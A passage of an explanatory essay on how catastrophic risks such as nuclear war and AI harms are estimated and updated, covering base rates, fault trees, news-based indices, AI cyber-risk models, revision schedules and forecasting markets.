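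A correction of that size matters for policy, but it is far smaller than the gap between 0.12% and 20%, so underestimating the speed of AI progress can't explain most of the disagreement about its danger. The AI Impacts series also supports this conclusion. Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' forecast date moved 12 years earlier, yet their median risk stayed at 5%. The next year, the date moved only five years earlier, and the median risk doubled.

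People who misjudged the technology this badly may also have misjudged its consequences. The error could go either way, since they may have underestimated how hard very capable systems are to control or how quickly the same systems will help people defend themselves. Some LEAP questions will soon start to test this. The median specialist expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progresses slowly and $31 billion if it progresses rapidly. Losses far above both figures would suggest that the panel had underestimated the harm as well as the technology, at least for crime, though cybercrime is very different from a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

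## How risk is estimated from past frequencies, accident models and news counts

Experts can disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about the probability of the same event. To get estimates that don't depend on which experts are invited, analysts count past events, model an accident as a chain of smaller failures, or count newspaper articles. These methods still require judgement about when to start the count, what probability to give a step in the chain, or which search words to use, but readers can see those choices and try different ones.

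### Eighty-one years without nuclear use

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Dividing no events by 81 years gives a risk of zero, which few people would believe. Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, avoids the zero by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. If the event happened in *s* of the past *n* years, the estimate for next year is:

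P = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds two imaginary years to the record, one with an event and one without. With no nuclear weapon used in war in 81 years, the estimated yearly probability is 1/83, or about 1.2%. The rule assumes that every yearly probability from 0 to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the record. A Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives more weight to probabilities near 0 and 100%. It adds half a year of each kind, so the estimate is 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. Both figures are higher than the 0.24% a year implied by the nuclear specialists' answers, but they cover any use of a nuclear weapon in war, whereas the specialists were judging an event with 10 million deaths.

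Switching between two reasonable assumptions halves the estimate because the record contains so little information. The record does make high rates unlikely, since the chance of 81 quiet years in a row would be only 5% at a yearly risk of 3.6%. But it hardly distinguishes between low rates. That chance is 44% at a yearly risk of 1% and 99% at 0.01%, so the evidence favours the lower rate by little more than two to one.

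The estimate also depends on the start date. Counting 1945 as a year with nuclear use doubles Laplace's estimate to 2.4%. Starting in 1955, when both superpowers had thousands of warheads, gives 1.4%.

This estimate would be almost useless as an indicator in a crisis, because it falls a little every year until a bomb goes off. It would have fallen from 5.3% in August 1962 to 5% in August 1963, despite the Cuban missile crisis in between. Another year without a bomb going off would lower it from today's 1.20% to 1.19%.

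The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year, although the number of nuclear-armed states, their weapons and their relations have all changed since 1945. Martin Hellman, a retired Stanford professor of electrical engineering, thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk between 1955 and 2021, though it made up only 0.13% of the time. If he is right, few years had a risk close to the historical average.

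A subtler problem is that only survivors can count past nuclear wars. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 8.5% if the yearly risk is 3%, and 92% if it is 0.1%, so such a record should favour the lower rate by about 11 to 1. But if any nuclear war would kill everyone, anyone looking back would see the same record whichever rate is true, and philosophers dispute how strongly it then supports the lower one. The problem is small for nuclear use in general, since a single bomb in a regional war would leave billions of people to record it. It grows with the severity of the outcome, so past frequency is least reliable for estimating the risk of human extinction.

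### Near misses and Hellman's estimates

Years without nuclear war provide more evidence about risk if we also consider how close they came to it. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* compares each year to a coin toss, with tails meaning no nuclear war. Every toss so far has landed on tails, and if each had landed flat at once, the coin would look heavily weighted towards tails. But in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the coin teetered on its edge before landing, which suggests that it is less heavily weighted.

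Hellman's example is the Concorde airliner, which had no fatal accidents before July 2000, when a tyre burst, pierced a fuel tank and started a fire that brought the plane down. An analyst could have seen the danger before the crash, because the early steps had already happened. Concorde's tyres had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of tyres on slower airliners, and more than a tenth of those failures had pierced a tank.

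Near misses are harder to count for nuclear war. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, accepts only two as major, the 1962 crisis and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. They were 21 years apart, and another 36 years had passed without a third, so he estimates an average of 57 years between such incidents. That average rests on a single completed gap. If one more equally serious incident had happened in those 57 years without becoming public, the estimate would halve. The political scientist Andrew Bennett warns that lists of close calls will stay biased and incomplete because governments keep some of the data secret. A near miss is also ambiguous evidence, because an optimist can count whatever stopped it from becoming a war as a safeguard that worked.

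In 2008 Hellman used this approach for what he believed was the first quantitative estimate of how often nuclear deterrence would fail. He considered only a crisis over Cuba and split the path to war into four steps, which he explains in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a handout for his students:

- He found three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year.
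- One of the three did start one. Multiplying 6% by a third gives 2% a year.
- He put the chance that a crisis would lead to nuclear use at 10–50%.
- He put the chance that nuclear use would grow into full-scale war at 10–50% as well.

Multiplying these together gives 0.02–0.5% a year. Hellman calls the range a lower bound because it leaves out every trigger except Cuba. Leaving out triggers does lower the estimate, but it could still be too high if he overestimated any of the steps.

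The estimate for the third step depends heavily on whose judgment is used. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at about 1 in 100. Hellman reasonably discounts Bundy's figure because the Americans didn't know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. Using Bundy's 1% as the low end would lower the bottom of Hellman's range tenfold, to 0.002% a year.

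Hellman later preferred a simpler argument. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) compares annual risks of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. A 10% risk is almost surely too high, because the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years. He thinks 0.1% is too low, because it implies that present policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale war. That leaves 1%, by which he means anything from about 0.3% to 3%.

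Hellman's case against an annual risk of 10% is strong, but his case against 0.1% is weaker than it looks. He expects a crisis like that of 1962 about once in 60 years and puts the chance that one would become a full-scale war at more than 10%. At exactly 10%, such crises would add only 0.17% a year, which is closer to the 0.1% he rejects than to the 1% he accepts. For these crises alone to produce 1% a year, 60% of them would have to end in full-scale war. Other causes could make up the difference, but then his argument depends on causes he doesn't quantify.

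His estimate can at least change quickly. Hellman's *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022) compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every 15 years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk rose from about 1% a year to about 17%. Events have not shown the wartime estimate to be wrong, because someone who plays once a year still has a 58% chance of surviving three years. But Hellman did not calculate it with a formula, so by this point the estimate was an expert's opinion, much like those in the surveys.

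### False alarms as a fault tree

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors use a more systematic version of Hellman's chain called a fault tree, which starts with the accident and works down through the failures that could cause it. They use an AND gate to join failures that must coincide, and multiply their probabilities. If any one failure would be enough, they use an OR gate, and for rare events the combined rate is roughly the sum of the individual rates.

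Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, built such a tree for a war that starts because the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it believes is a counter-attack. They assumed that both countries review alarms roughly as the Americans do:

1. When one type of sensor, such as a satellite, indicates a missile launch, operators hold a Missile Display Conference to check it. The United States had between 43 and 255 of these a year from 1977 to 1983.
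2. If a second type of sensor, such as radar, agrees, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. There were either none or two in each of those years.
3. If confidence in the warning is high, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president. The United States is not known to have held one over a false alarm.
4. The president decides whether to launch before incoming missiles could prevent a coordinated response.

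The checks become weaker in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that a minor alarm can then count as serious if operators can't explain it in time. At the average rate of those seven years, the two countries would have a total of about 17 minor alarms in a three-week crisis. An alarm takes about three and a half minutes to resolve on average. In the model, Russian leaders facing land-based missiles in a crisis most likely have 16 minutes, and the chance that an alarm takes longer than that to resolve is about 1%. They have at most one minute if the missiles come from a nearby submarine, which raises the chance to at least about 75%.

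A small tree for ordinary times, using inputs from Barrett and colleagues, shows how the estimate is calculated. Six serious alarms in seven years in one country imply about 1.7 a year across two countries, or 63 over the 37 years the model covers. If none of the 63 reached a leader, Laplace's rule gives a 1/65 chance, or 1.5%, that the next one will. For the final decision, their appendix uses a single case from 1995, when Russian leaders considered a response to what turned out to be a Norwegian scientific rocket and didn't launch. The same rule then gives a launch probability of 1/3. Multiplying the alarm rate by these two probabilities gives about 0.9% a year.

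| Change to the small tree | Launches a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87% |
| Half as many serious alarms, with the 1.5% recalculated | 0.85% |
| One of the 63 alarms reached a leader | 1.7% |
| A leader who gets a warning launches 2.5% of the time | 0.07% |
| A leader who gets a warning launches 78% of the time | 2.0% |

The result depends most on the leader's decision. The two values in the last rows are the ends of the middle 90% of the range that the formula allows after a single case, and they change the result about thirtyfold. Halving the number of alarms hardly matters, because fewer harmless alarms are also weaker evidence that the checks work. Together, the first two inputs imply that a false warning reaches a leader once every 38 years, almost exactly what Laplace's rule would give for 37 years without one. The tree therefore still relies on a frequency estimate, now for false warnings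 that reach a leader instead of for war, and the absence of such warnings is just as hard to interpret.

The full model gives a mean risk of 2% a year and a median of 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. About half of the mean risk comes from outside crises. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3%. The most important uncertainties included the time available for a decision, the chance that a leader would launch, and the yearly number of serious alarms, which is zero in some runs of the model.

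Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give less weight to particular values than to ranges and trends, and the model is more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating a precise probability. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If each took its forces off alert half the time without the other being able to tell when, it would fall to 0.5%. This comparison is still useful to someone who thinks all the probabilities are too high, though the size of the reductions depends on how much of the danger comes from short warning times.

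Such a model is hard to keep up to date because NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command, has not released false-alarm figures since the mid-1980s. The counts used in the 2013 model were already three decades old. New sensors may have made alarms more or less common, but outsiders can't tell which. In a 2016 paper for RAND, a US research organisation, Barrett wrote that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk.

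By 2020, Congress had ordered a study of how to analyse nuclear risks, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory traces to a proposal by Hellman. The resulting National Academies report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), reviews the strengths and weaknesses of the available methods but gives no alternative to Hellman's 1% estimate. It defines risk as including the uncertainty about what might happen and with what result. By that definition, an estimate of "2% a year" is incomplete without its range of 0.02% to 7%.

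The first report used only unclassified information. For the second phase, the National Academies planned a classified report with an unclassified summary. Officials with access to alarm records could fill in some of the missing inputs, but they couldn't look up what a president would do, and the public would have to trust the result. Hellman himself points out that a cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas crises vary in severity and depend heavily on human behaviour.

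### Counting newspaper articles

An indicator based on news can change every day. The best-known example is the Geopolitical Risk Index, published by the economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello. *Measuring Geopolitical Risk* (Caldara and Iacoviello, 2022) describes it as a measure of adverse geopolitical events and the risks that go with them. A computer search calculates the share of newspaper articles that contain certain combinations of words. The recent index uses ten newspapers and starts in 1985, while a historical version uses three and goes back to 1900.

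The share is then rescaled so that an average period equals 100. Caldara and Iacoviello's *Geopolitical Risk Index* describes an earlier version in which the average for 2000–2009 was 100. If 2% of articles matched the search in that decade, a month with 1,200 matches among 40,000 articles, or 3%, would have an index of 150. Dividing by the total number of articles corrects for newspapers growing and shrinking, but a long election campaign can then lower the index by filling the pages with other news.

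Daily values use the same method with far fewer articles. If 20 articles match on an average day, chance will typically move the count by four or five, or about 22%. Over a month with 600 matches, it will typically move the count by about 4%. Real counts vary more than this because several papers cover the same speech. A month of high readings is therefore stronger evidence of a real change than a one-day jump, which may mean little.

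One group of search terms covers nuclear tensions. Articles about nuclear threats contributed an unusually large share of the index during the Cold War. The search can't separate reports that a government is preparing to use a nuclear weapon from columns worrying that it might. An article arguing that fears of nuclear war are overblown could contain the same words as one arguing the opposite.

Caldara and Iacoviello write that their index captures tensions "as perceived by the press, the public, global investors, and policymakers". It therefore measures attention as well as danger, and either can rise without the other. Secret dangers don't appear in the index at all. The story of the Soviet nuclear torpedoes off Cuba became public only in 2002, so no newspaper count from 1962 could reflect it. Attention can also rise without any change in the chance of nuclear war, as when terrorists attack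 a city with conventional bombs. In the earlier version, the first group of search words covered military tensions involving the US, so the index could more easily miss a confrontation between two other countries.

Unlike the clocks, the index has a record that economists can test. When it rises, investment and employment tend to fall afterwards, and the probability of an economic disaster increases. This is good evidence that the index contains real information, but it doesn't show how to convert a reading into a probability of war. There have been too few great wars to work that out.

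News counts can also be updated quickly. In *Geopolitical Risk*, an early description of the project, Caldara and Iacoviello promised an update around the tenth of each month, with a preliminary reading for the month in progress. The method requires no meeting or vote, and anyone with access to the newspapers can repeat it.

### From test scores to harm in AI

Past frequency helps least with AI. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, but the risk estimated from that record depends on when the count starts. Starting with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gives about four years, and Laplace's rule then puts the yearly risk at 1/6, or 17%. Starting with the 1956 summer workshop that gave the field its name gives 70 years and a yearly risk of 1.4%. Neither period is a defensible sample of the future, because the systems of 2026 can do things that those of 2022 could not. Newspaper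 articles would be easy to count, but the number would rise with every product launch.

The remaining option is a model that combines estimates of separate factors. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a review of early attempts, includes a proposal to multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. Tests of AI models can inform the first factor, but they can't measure the other two, which concern people and institutions.

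Researchers have gone furthest with cybercrime, where they have past attacks to learn from. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with a set of attack scenarios and estimates each one's risk without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics attackers use at each stage of an intrusion. It then estimates how each part of the risk changes when attackers have an AI model with a given score on two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench uses puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses flaws in real software for which companies had paid rewards.

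The estimates then go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities linked to it. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of harm. The outputs include the proportional increase in expected harm due to AI, the tactics AI helps most, and the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty.

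Breaking an attack into steps can show where AI would add the most risk. In a hypothetical attack, criminals must get into a network, move through it to the valuable machines, and extort a payment, with success rates of 80%, 5% and 50%. They succeed in 2% of attempts. If AI raises the first rate to 95%, the overall rate reaches only about 2.4%, but if it raises the second from 5% to 20%, the overall rate reaches 8%. With 1,000 attempts a year and a loss of $1 million per success, that second change raises the expected annual damage from $20 million to $80 million. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives movement through a target's systems as an example of a bottleneck, and argues that finding one shows defenders where to concentrate.

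Converting a test score into those percentages is the hard part. *Mapping* showed cybersecurity experts tasks of increasing difficulty that an AI model could solve. At each level, it asked how likely attackers with access to such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, in which they make estimates, discuss them, and then estimate again. Their answers produce a curve that converts a test score into a probability.

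Expert opinion is therefore still needed, but experts now estimate how likely a given step is with a given tool, rather than how likely a catastrophe is. This question suits security specialists better because it resembles what they see at work. Still, they have to imagine attackers with a tool that few of them have faced, and a competition puzzle has no defender who notices the intrusion and shuts the machine down. According to the study, early models must rely heavily on elicitation, but direct evidence from tests and trials is expected to replace some of it later.

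With a finished curve, an analyst could test a newly released model, read off the new probabilities and publish a new estimate within days, without reconvening the panel. The cyber project also uses language models to produce some of the estimates and compares them with people's, which would make it easy to refresh the whole network. But several answers from one language model aren't independent opinions, because a mistake in its training could affect all of them in the same direction.

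The curve also ends once a model solves everything on the test, as GPT-6 Astra did on ExploitBench. A risk model tied to that benchmark would have to give any stronger successor the same estimate. Defenders also learn to use AI, so a score that implied a 20% success rate in 2025 might imply a lower one two years later. Keeping the indicator current therefore requires new tests and another expert elicitation.

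Extending this approach from crime to catastrophe is much harder. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) attempt it in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, using methods from nuclear power and aerospace. Their workbook guides an assessor through the ways an AI system could harm society and combines the results into a report card with estimates of absolute risk. Using it could make assessors write down assumptions they now leave unstated, which would be worthwhile even if nobody believed the estimates.

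Reactor engineers, however, have a blueprint and failure records for their valves and pumps. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, researchers often disagree about both the structure of a catastrophic AI scenario and the values to put into it. Modelers can give an unknown value a wide range, as Barrett and colleagues did for a president's decision to launch. But a branch they leave out adds nothing to the total, so a fault tree for loss of control could give a reassuringly low number because its makers hadn't thought of an important route.

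## Revision rules and the cost of delay

A survey result, a fault tree or a clock setting starts to go out of date the day its makers publish it, and their revision rule determines how long they wait to update it.

| Revision rule | What starts a review | Who may call one | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | A date | Nobody needs to | Events between dates go unreported |
| Event-driven | An event of a stated kind | Whoever judges that the event has happened | Vague triggers, and more reviews after bad news than after good |
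| Continuous | Any new forecast, trade or data | Any participant | Old forecasts linger, or too few people take part |

When reviews have a fixed date, nobody has to argue that one is needed. The Bulletin's Board can also act between scheduled reviews, but no event obliges it to meet, which weakens that power. An AI developer that has promised to test every new model before release has less discretion than the Board, because outsiders can see when it releases a model.

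### What a fixed interval costs

If a publisher reviews its indicator at intervals of length *T* and events are spread evenly over time, the delay between an event and the next review ranges from almost zero to almost *T*, and averages *T*/2. Preparing the new reading adds to this delay. Editions of the AI Safety Index are about six months apart, and the latest appeared about five weeks after its cutoff for evidence, so an event takes roughly four months on average to affect a grade.

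A short crisis may end before any review begins. If it lasts for a time *d*, shorter than the interval *T* between reviews, the chance that a review falls within it is *d*/*T*. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, so a yearly review would have a 13/365 chance, or 3.6%, of falling within a crisis of that length. With one such crisis a decade, a review would fall within one about once in 280 years. Even then, the new reading might come too late, since the Bulletin announces in January what its Board discussed in November.

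Delay does more harm when the quantity being measured grows quickly. A quantity that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) during a lag of *L* months. If some measure of AI's abilities doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in six months and 8 in twelve.

| Time between reviews | Average wait | Chance that a review falls in a 13-day crisis | Growth between reviews, if the quantity doubles every four months |
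|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 3.6% | × 8 |
| Six months | 3 months | 7% | × 2.8 |
| One month | 15 days | 43% | × 1.2 |
| One week | 3.5 days | Certain | × 1.04 |

Averaged over the year, the true value is about 3.4 times the figure from the last yearly review. This is more than the 2.8 times reached after six months, the average wait, because the value grows most in the last few months.

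A publisher can avoid much of this error without meeting more often. If it knows in January that the quantity doubles every four months, it can publish a forecast for each month of the year instead of a single value. It then needs a review only when the quantity departs from the forecast. If the publisher expected one doubling in a year and three occurred, its December forecast would be too low by a factor of four.

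### Which danger the reading should follow

Whether a yearly review is too slow for nuclear war depends on how the risk is distributed over time. Take an invented world with a steady background risk of 0.2% a year. Once a decade, on average, it also has a crisis that carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The average yearly risk is

0.2% + (1/10 × 5%) = 0.7%

and crises account for 0.5 of the 0.7 points, or about 71%. The table shows what two correct indicators would report in this world, one covering the next 30 days and the other the next 20 years.

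| When someone takes the reading | Next 30 days | Next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | 0.06% | 13% |
| The first day of a 13-day crisis | 5% | 17.5% |
| After the crisis, with the same assumptions | 0.06% | 13% |
| After the crisis, if crises now seem likely every five years | 0.10% | 21.5% |

At the start of the crisis, the 30-day reading rises almost ninetyfold, while the 20-year reading rises by about a third. The 20-year reading changes most in the last row, where the crisis has led people to expect more crises.

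A yearly indicator can therefore miss every crisis and still be right about long-run danger, as long as its makers include the crises they expect. If they judged only by conditions on the day of the review, which is nearly always quiet, they would report a risk near 0.2% and leave out 71% of the risk.

The 5% is the least reliable number in the example. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops at which specialists and forecasters estimated how far imaginary crises, each starting with 25 deaths, would escalate. For one crisis involving China, their estimates of the chance of nuclear strikes on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Some of that spread doesn't matter, because one in ten billion and one in a quadrillion are both negligible. But the highest estimate was about 9%, so the participants disagreed about whether the crisis was worth worrying about. Publishing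 a range is therefore even more important for a fast reading of crisis risk than for a slow one.

Governments act on estimates of nuclear risk. The journalist Bob Woodward, whom the Carnegie Endowment cites, reported that an American intelligence assessment from autumn 2022 put the chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The resulting fear apparently led Washington to start a diplomatic campaign warning Moscow against nuclear use. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that even a rise from 5% to 15% would have been extremely serious.

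The Kherson estimate was conditional, so it included its own revision rule. An official who had read it knew what the new probability would be if the encirclement happened, without waiting for analysts to meet. Organizations that set public indicators could do the same by publishing a short list of possible events and the reading each would produce. The multipliers in the 2024 nuclear survey come close to such a list.

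### Testing whether revisions are rational

An indicator that responds quickly can also move too much. Analysts can check for this without knowing the true risk, provided the indicator gives the probability of a fixed event, such as a nuclear catastrophe before 2045.

The check starts from a simple requirement. A forecaster who says 5% today but fully expects to say 8% next month already has reason to say 8% now. Today's probability should therefore equal the expected value of tomorrow's, which is the average of all the values it might take, weighted by their chances. If π is the probability and *t* is today:

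π(*t*) = E[π(*t* + 1)]

A forecast of the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 usually drifts down as the date approaches. This drift is balanced by the small chance that the catastrophe happens and the forecast jumps to 100%.

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive a second requirement from the first. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), where π is the probability. Uncertainty is therefore highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who revises correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so their estimates should move a lot only if, on average, they are learning a lot.

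Their example is a person who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the estimate drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

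By the same arithmetic, a forecast of 5% has an expected total movement of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 before the question is settled. If a crisis pushes the forecast from 5% to 15%, and it falls back to 5% when the crisis passes, that swing adds 0.02 to the total. Three such false alarms exceed the expected total, but they don't prove that the forecaster overreacts, because some forecasters who update correctly will have an unlucky run of scares. Under the simplest bound that Augenblick and Rabin offer, about 48 of these swings would be needed to reject, at the usual 95% level, the hypothesis that a single forecaster is updating correctly.

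Too little movement is even harder to detect in a single forecast. If no catastrophe happens, a sound forecast can fall from 5% to zero in steps so small that they add up to almost no movement. A forecaster who updates too slowly might produce much the same series of forecasts.

The test has more power with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others. Prices for sports bets on the exchange Betfair moved about as much as the fall in uncertainty justified, once the researchers had removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise. This is some evidence that markets filter out individual overreaction, though that is easier in a busy sports market than on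 a question about nuclear war.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If that holds for catastrophic risks, a team that reads the news every day will probably overreact to a threatening speech and underreact to a real change, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that Metaculus forecasts were less accurate on questions where they moved more. Overreaction could explain this, but so could the fact that hard questions produce more surprises.

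This test cannot be applied to the Doomsday Clock. Augenblick and Rabin point out that movements can be judged too large only on a known scale. A value that keeps jumping between 0.01 and 0.99 is very suspicious if it is a probability, but ordinary if it estimates something that could lie anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. The Clock's seconds have no such scale, so the four-second move in 2026 could be an overreaction, an underreaction or exactly right.

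A run of moves in one direction doesn't prove that an indicator is being updated badly. All eight changes to the Doomsday Clock since 2012 have been towards midnight, and a fair coin would land the same way eight times in a row only once in 128 attempts. But a forecaster who updates correctly can make many small moves in one direction if they are balanced by a small chance of a large move in the other. The Clock also describes present danger, which can grow predictably for years. A probability for "the next 12 months" can also rise predictably, because it refers to a different 12 months each time.

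### When events start the review

Event-driven revision should be ideal for crises, because a review begins when an event occurs. Its usual weakness is a vague trigger, such as IMD's "as developments necessitate".

Precise-looking wording can also leave it unclear whether a trigger has been met. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked whether Russia would order a "general mobilization" before 2023. The question's definitions didn't properly cover the partial mobilization Russia ordered, so the platform had to leave the question unresolved. It did the same with a question on whether Russian troops would enter Kyiv in 2022, because nobody could establish whether at least 100 had entered. In June 2026, Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reported a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a betting contract's requirement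 of "permanent" peace. A publisher using any of these events as its trigger would have spent the crucial days arguing about whether to hold a review.

A clear trigger may also come too late. A publisher might promise a review once fighting between two nuclear powers has killed 100 people, since a death count seems objective. But participants' estimates in the Carnegie Endowment workshops implied that if an adversary of the United States put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40–45% chance that it did so before 100 people had died. The publisher would do better to make an alert a second trigger, though a government may keep an alert secret.

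Bad news also triggers reviews more readily than good news, because an invasion or a missile test happens on a particular day, while an improvement is often a year in which nothing went wrong. Suppose six developments each raise the danger by one unit and six others each lower it by one, but the publisher adjusts its reading for only four of the bad ones and one of the good ones. The reading ends three units higher although the danger hasn't changed.

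The end of a crisis is especially easy to miss. In the invented world with one crisis a decade, a publisher could correctly raise its 20-year reading from 13% to 17.5% on the first day. If no event then marks the return to normal, the reading stays at 17.5% until someone lowers it. Publishers could prevent this by giving every event-driven rise an expiry date, perhaps 90 days later, when they must renew or withdraw it. They could also pair each trigger with its opposite, so that a new arms treaty starts a review, as the collapse of one does.

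If the triggers are too sensitive, readers get a stream of small changes. Sentinel's weekly bulletin *NATO may shoot down Russian jets next time, US gov may shutdown* (September 2025) described the probability of Russia using a nuclear weapon in the next year as "slightly rising". That may well have been correct, but it's hard to know how anyone should respond to it.

False alarms soon outnumber real ones when the event is rare. If a weekly indicator issues a warning whenever its reading jumps by an unusual amount, and ordinary noise causes such a jump in one week out of 20, it will give about 26 false warnings a decade. With one real crisis in that time, a reader who acts on every warning will be wrong 26 times out of 27, and most readers will stop acting long before then. Credit ratings and volcano alert levels limit this problem by moving only in steps, but they don't show a slow deterioration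 until it amounts to a whole step.

### Forecasts that can change at any time

On Metaculus, any user can enter a probability and change it at any time until the question closes. The platform publishes the median of users' latest forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. No committee has to meet, so unexpected news can move the median within minutes if enough people respond to it.

Forecasters can update their forecasts continuously, but many don't, because they have forgotten the question or lost interest. To limit stale forecasts, Metaculus by default withdraws each one after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. That is about five weeks for a one-year question and two years for a 20-year question. Forecasts about a distant catastrophe can therefore stay in the median for twice as long as a Doomsday Clock setting stands without review.

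Removing old forecasts can change the median even when nobody has changed their mind and nothing has happened in the world. In an example from the platform's instructions, Alex says 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, so the median is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%. One departure hardly matters on a question with hundreds of active forecasters, but on an obscure question about nuclear escalation, readers could mistake the effect of a few departures for a response to new events.

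Rare events are also hard to forecast on Metaculus because it accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. The nuclear specialists' estimate of 5% by 2045 works out at about 0.02% a month, so the lowest forecast Metaculus allows for such a catastrophe in the next month is about five times their estimate. The limit doesn't matter over 20 years, but it does over the short periods in which a continuous indicator should be most useful.

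A small, committed team can avoid stale forecasts by answering together on a schedule. Sentinel, a group that includes the forecaster Nuño Sempere, publishes a weekly brief on global risks with probabilities from its members. This is still calendar revision, but a 13-day crisis cannot fall between two weekly issues. Coloured markers in the titles give readers a quick signal before they reach the numbers. *US seizes Iranian cargo ship, Iran-US peace talks uncertain, cyberattack estimates* (Sempere, 2026), for example, has a yellow marker.

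On 23 February 2026, Sentinel put the chance of an American strike on Iran at 38% by 8 March, 66% by the end of March and 79% by the end of June. The strikes began on 28 February. One event can't show that 38% was right, and a forecaster who had said 80% would have looked more accurate. But Sentinel had warned readers five days ahead that war within two weeks was a serious possibility.

It also gave the spread of opinion within the team, from 25% to 51% for the earliest date. If the figure had risen from 38% to 42% the following week, readers could have seen that the change was small compared with this disagreement. The same issue also forecast what would happen if the United States struck by the end of June. In that case, the team gave a 78% chance that 30 days without American strikes would have passed by the midterm elections on 3 November. Readers therefore already had an estimate of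 how likely the fighting was to stop before the bombing began.

The team also asks about good news. In summer 2026, Sentinel gave a 53% chance of a new ceasefire between Iran and the United States taking effect before September. Including such questions every week is a simple way to avoid noticing only deterioration. But the range on the ceasefire question was 21% to 70%, so the weekly schedule had not made the team more certain of the answer. A small group is also fragile, because nobody else has a duty to produce the next issue if its members become too busy or run out of money.

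### Betting on a nuclear detonation

A prediction market gives people a financial reason to keep its estimate current by trading on new information at once. In a typical contract, a "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the share costs 22 cents, traders as a group are treating the event as about 22% likely. Anyone who thinks the chance is higher can buy "yes" shares, which pushes the price up, and anyone who thinks it is lower can buy "no" shares.

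Polymarket, a betting platform that uses cryptocurrency, took bets on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate by the end of March 2026, by the end of June, or before 2027. According to Futurism's *Polymarket Quietly Takes Down Bet On Nuclear Detonation*, people staked $10,000 on the Friday before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. By the following Tuesday, the daily total was almost $244,000, and Polymarket advertised a 22% chance of a detonation that year. It had taken the market down by Wednesday morning, without explaining why.

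The Daily Dot's *Polymarket quietly pulls nuclear detonation prediction market after it draws nearly $850K* reproduced a post from that Tuesday giving a 17% chance of a detonation by the end of June. Traders were therefore placing about three-quarters of the year's remaining risk in the next four months, as one would expect of an estimate made just after a war had begun.

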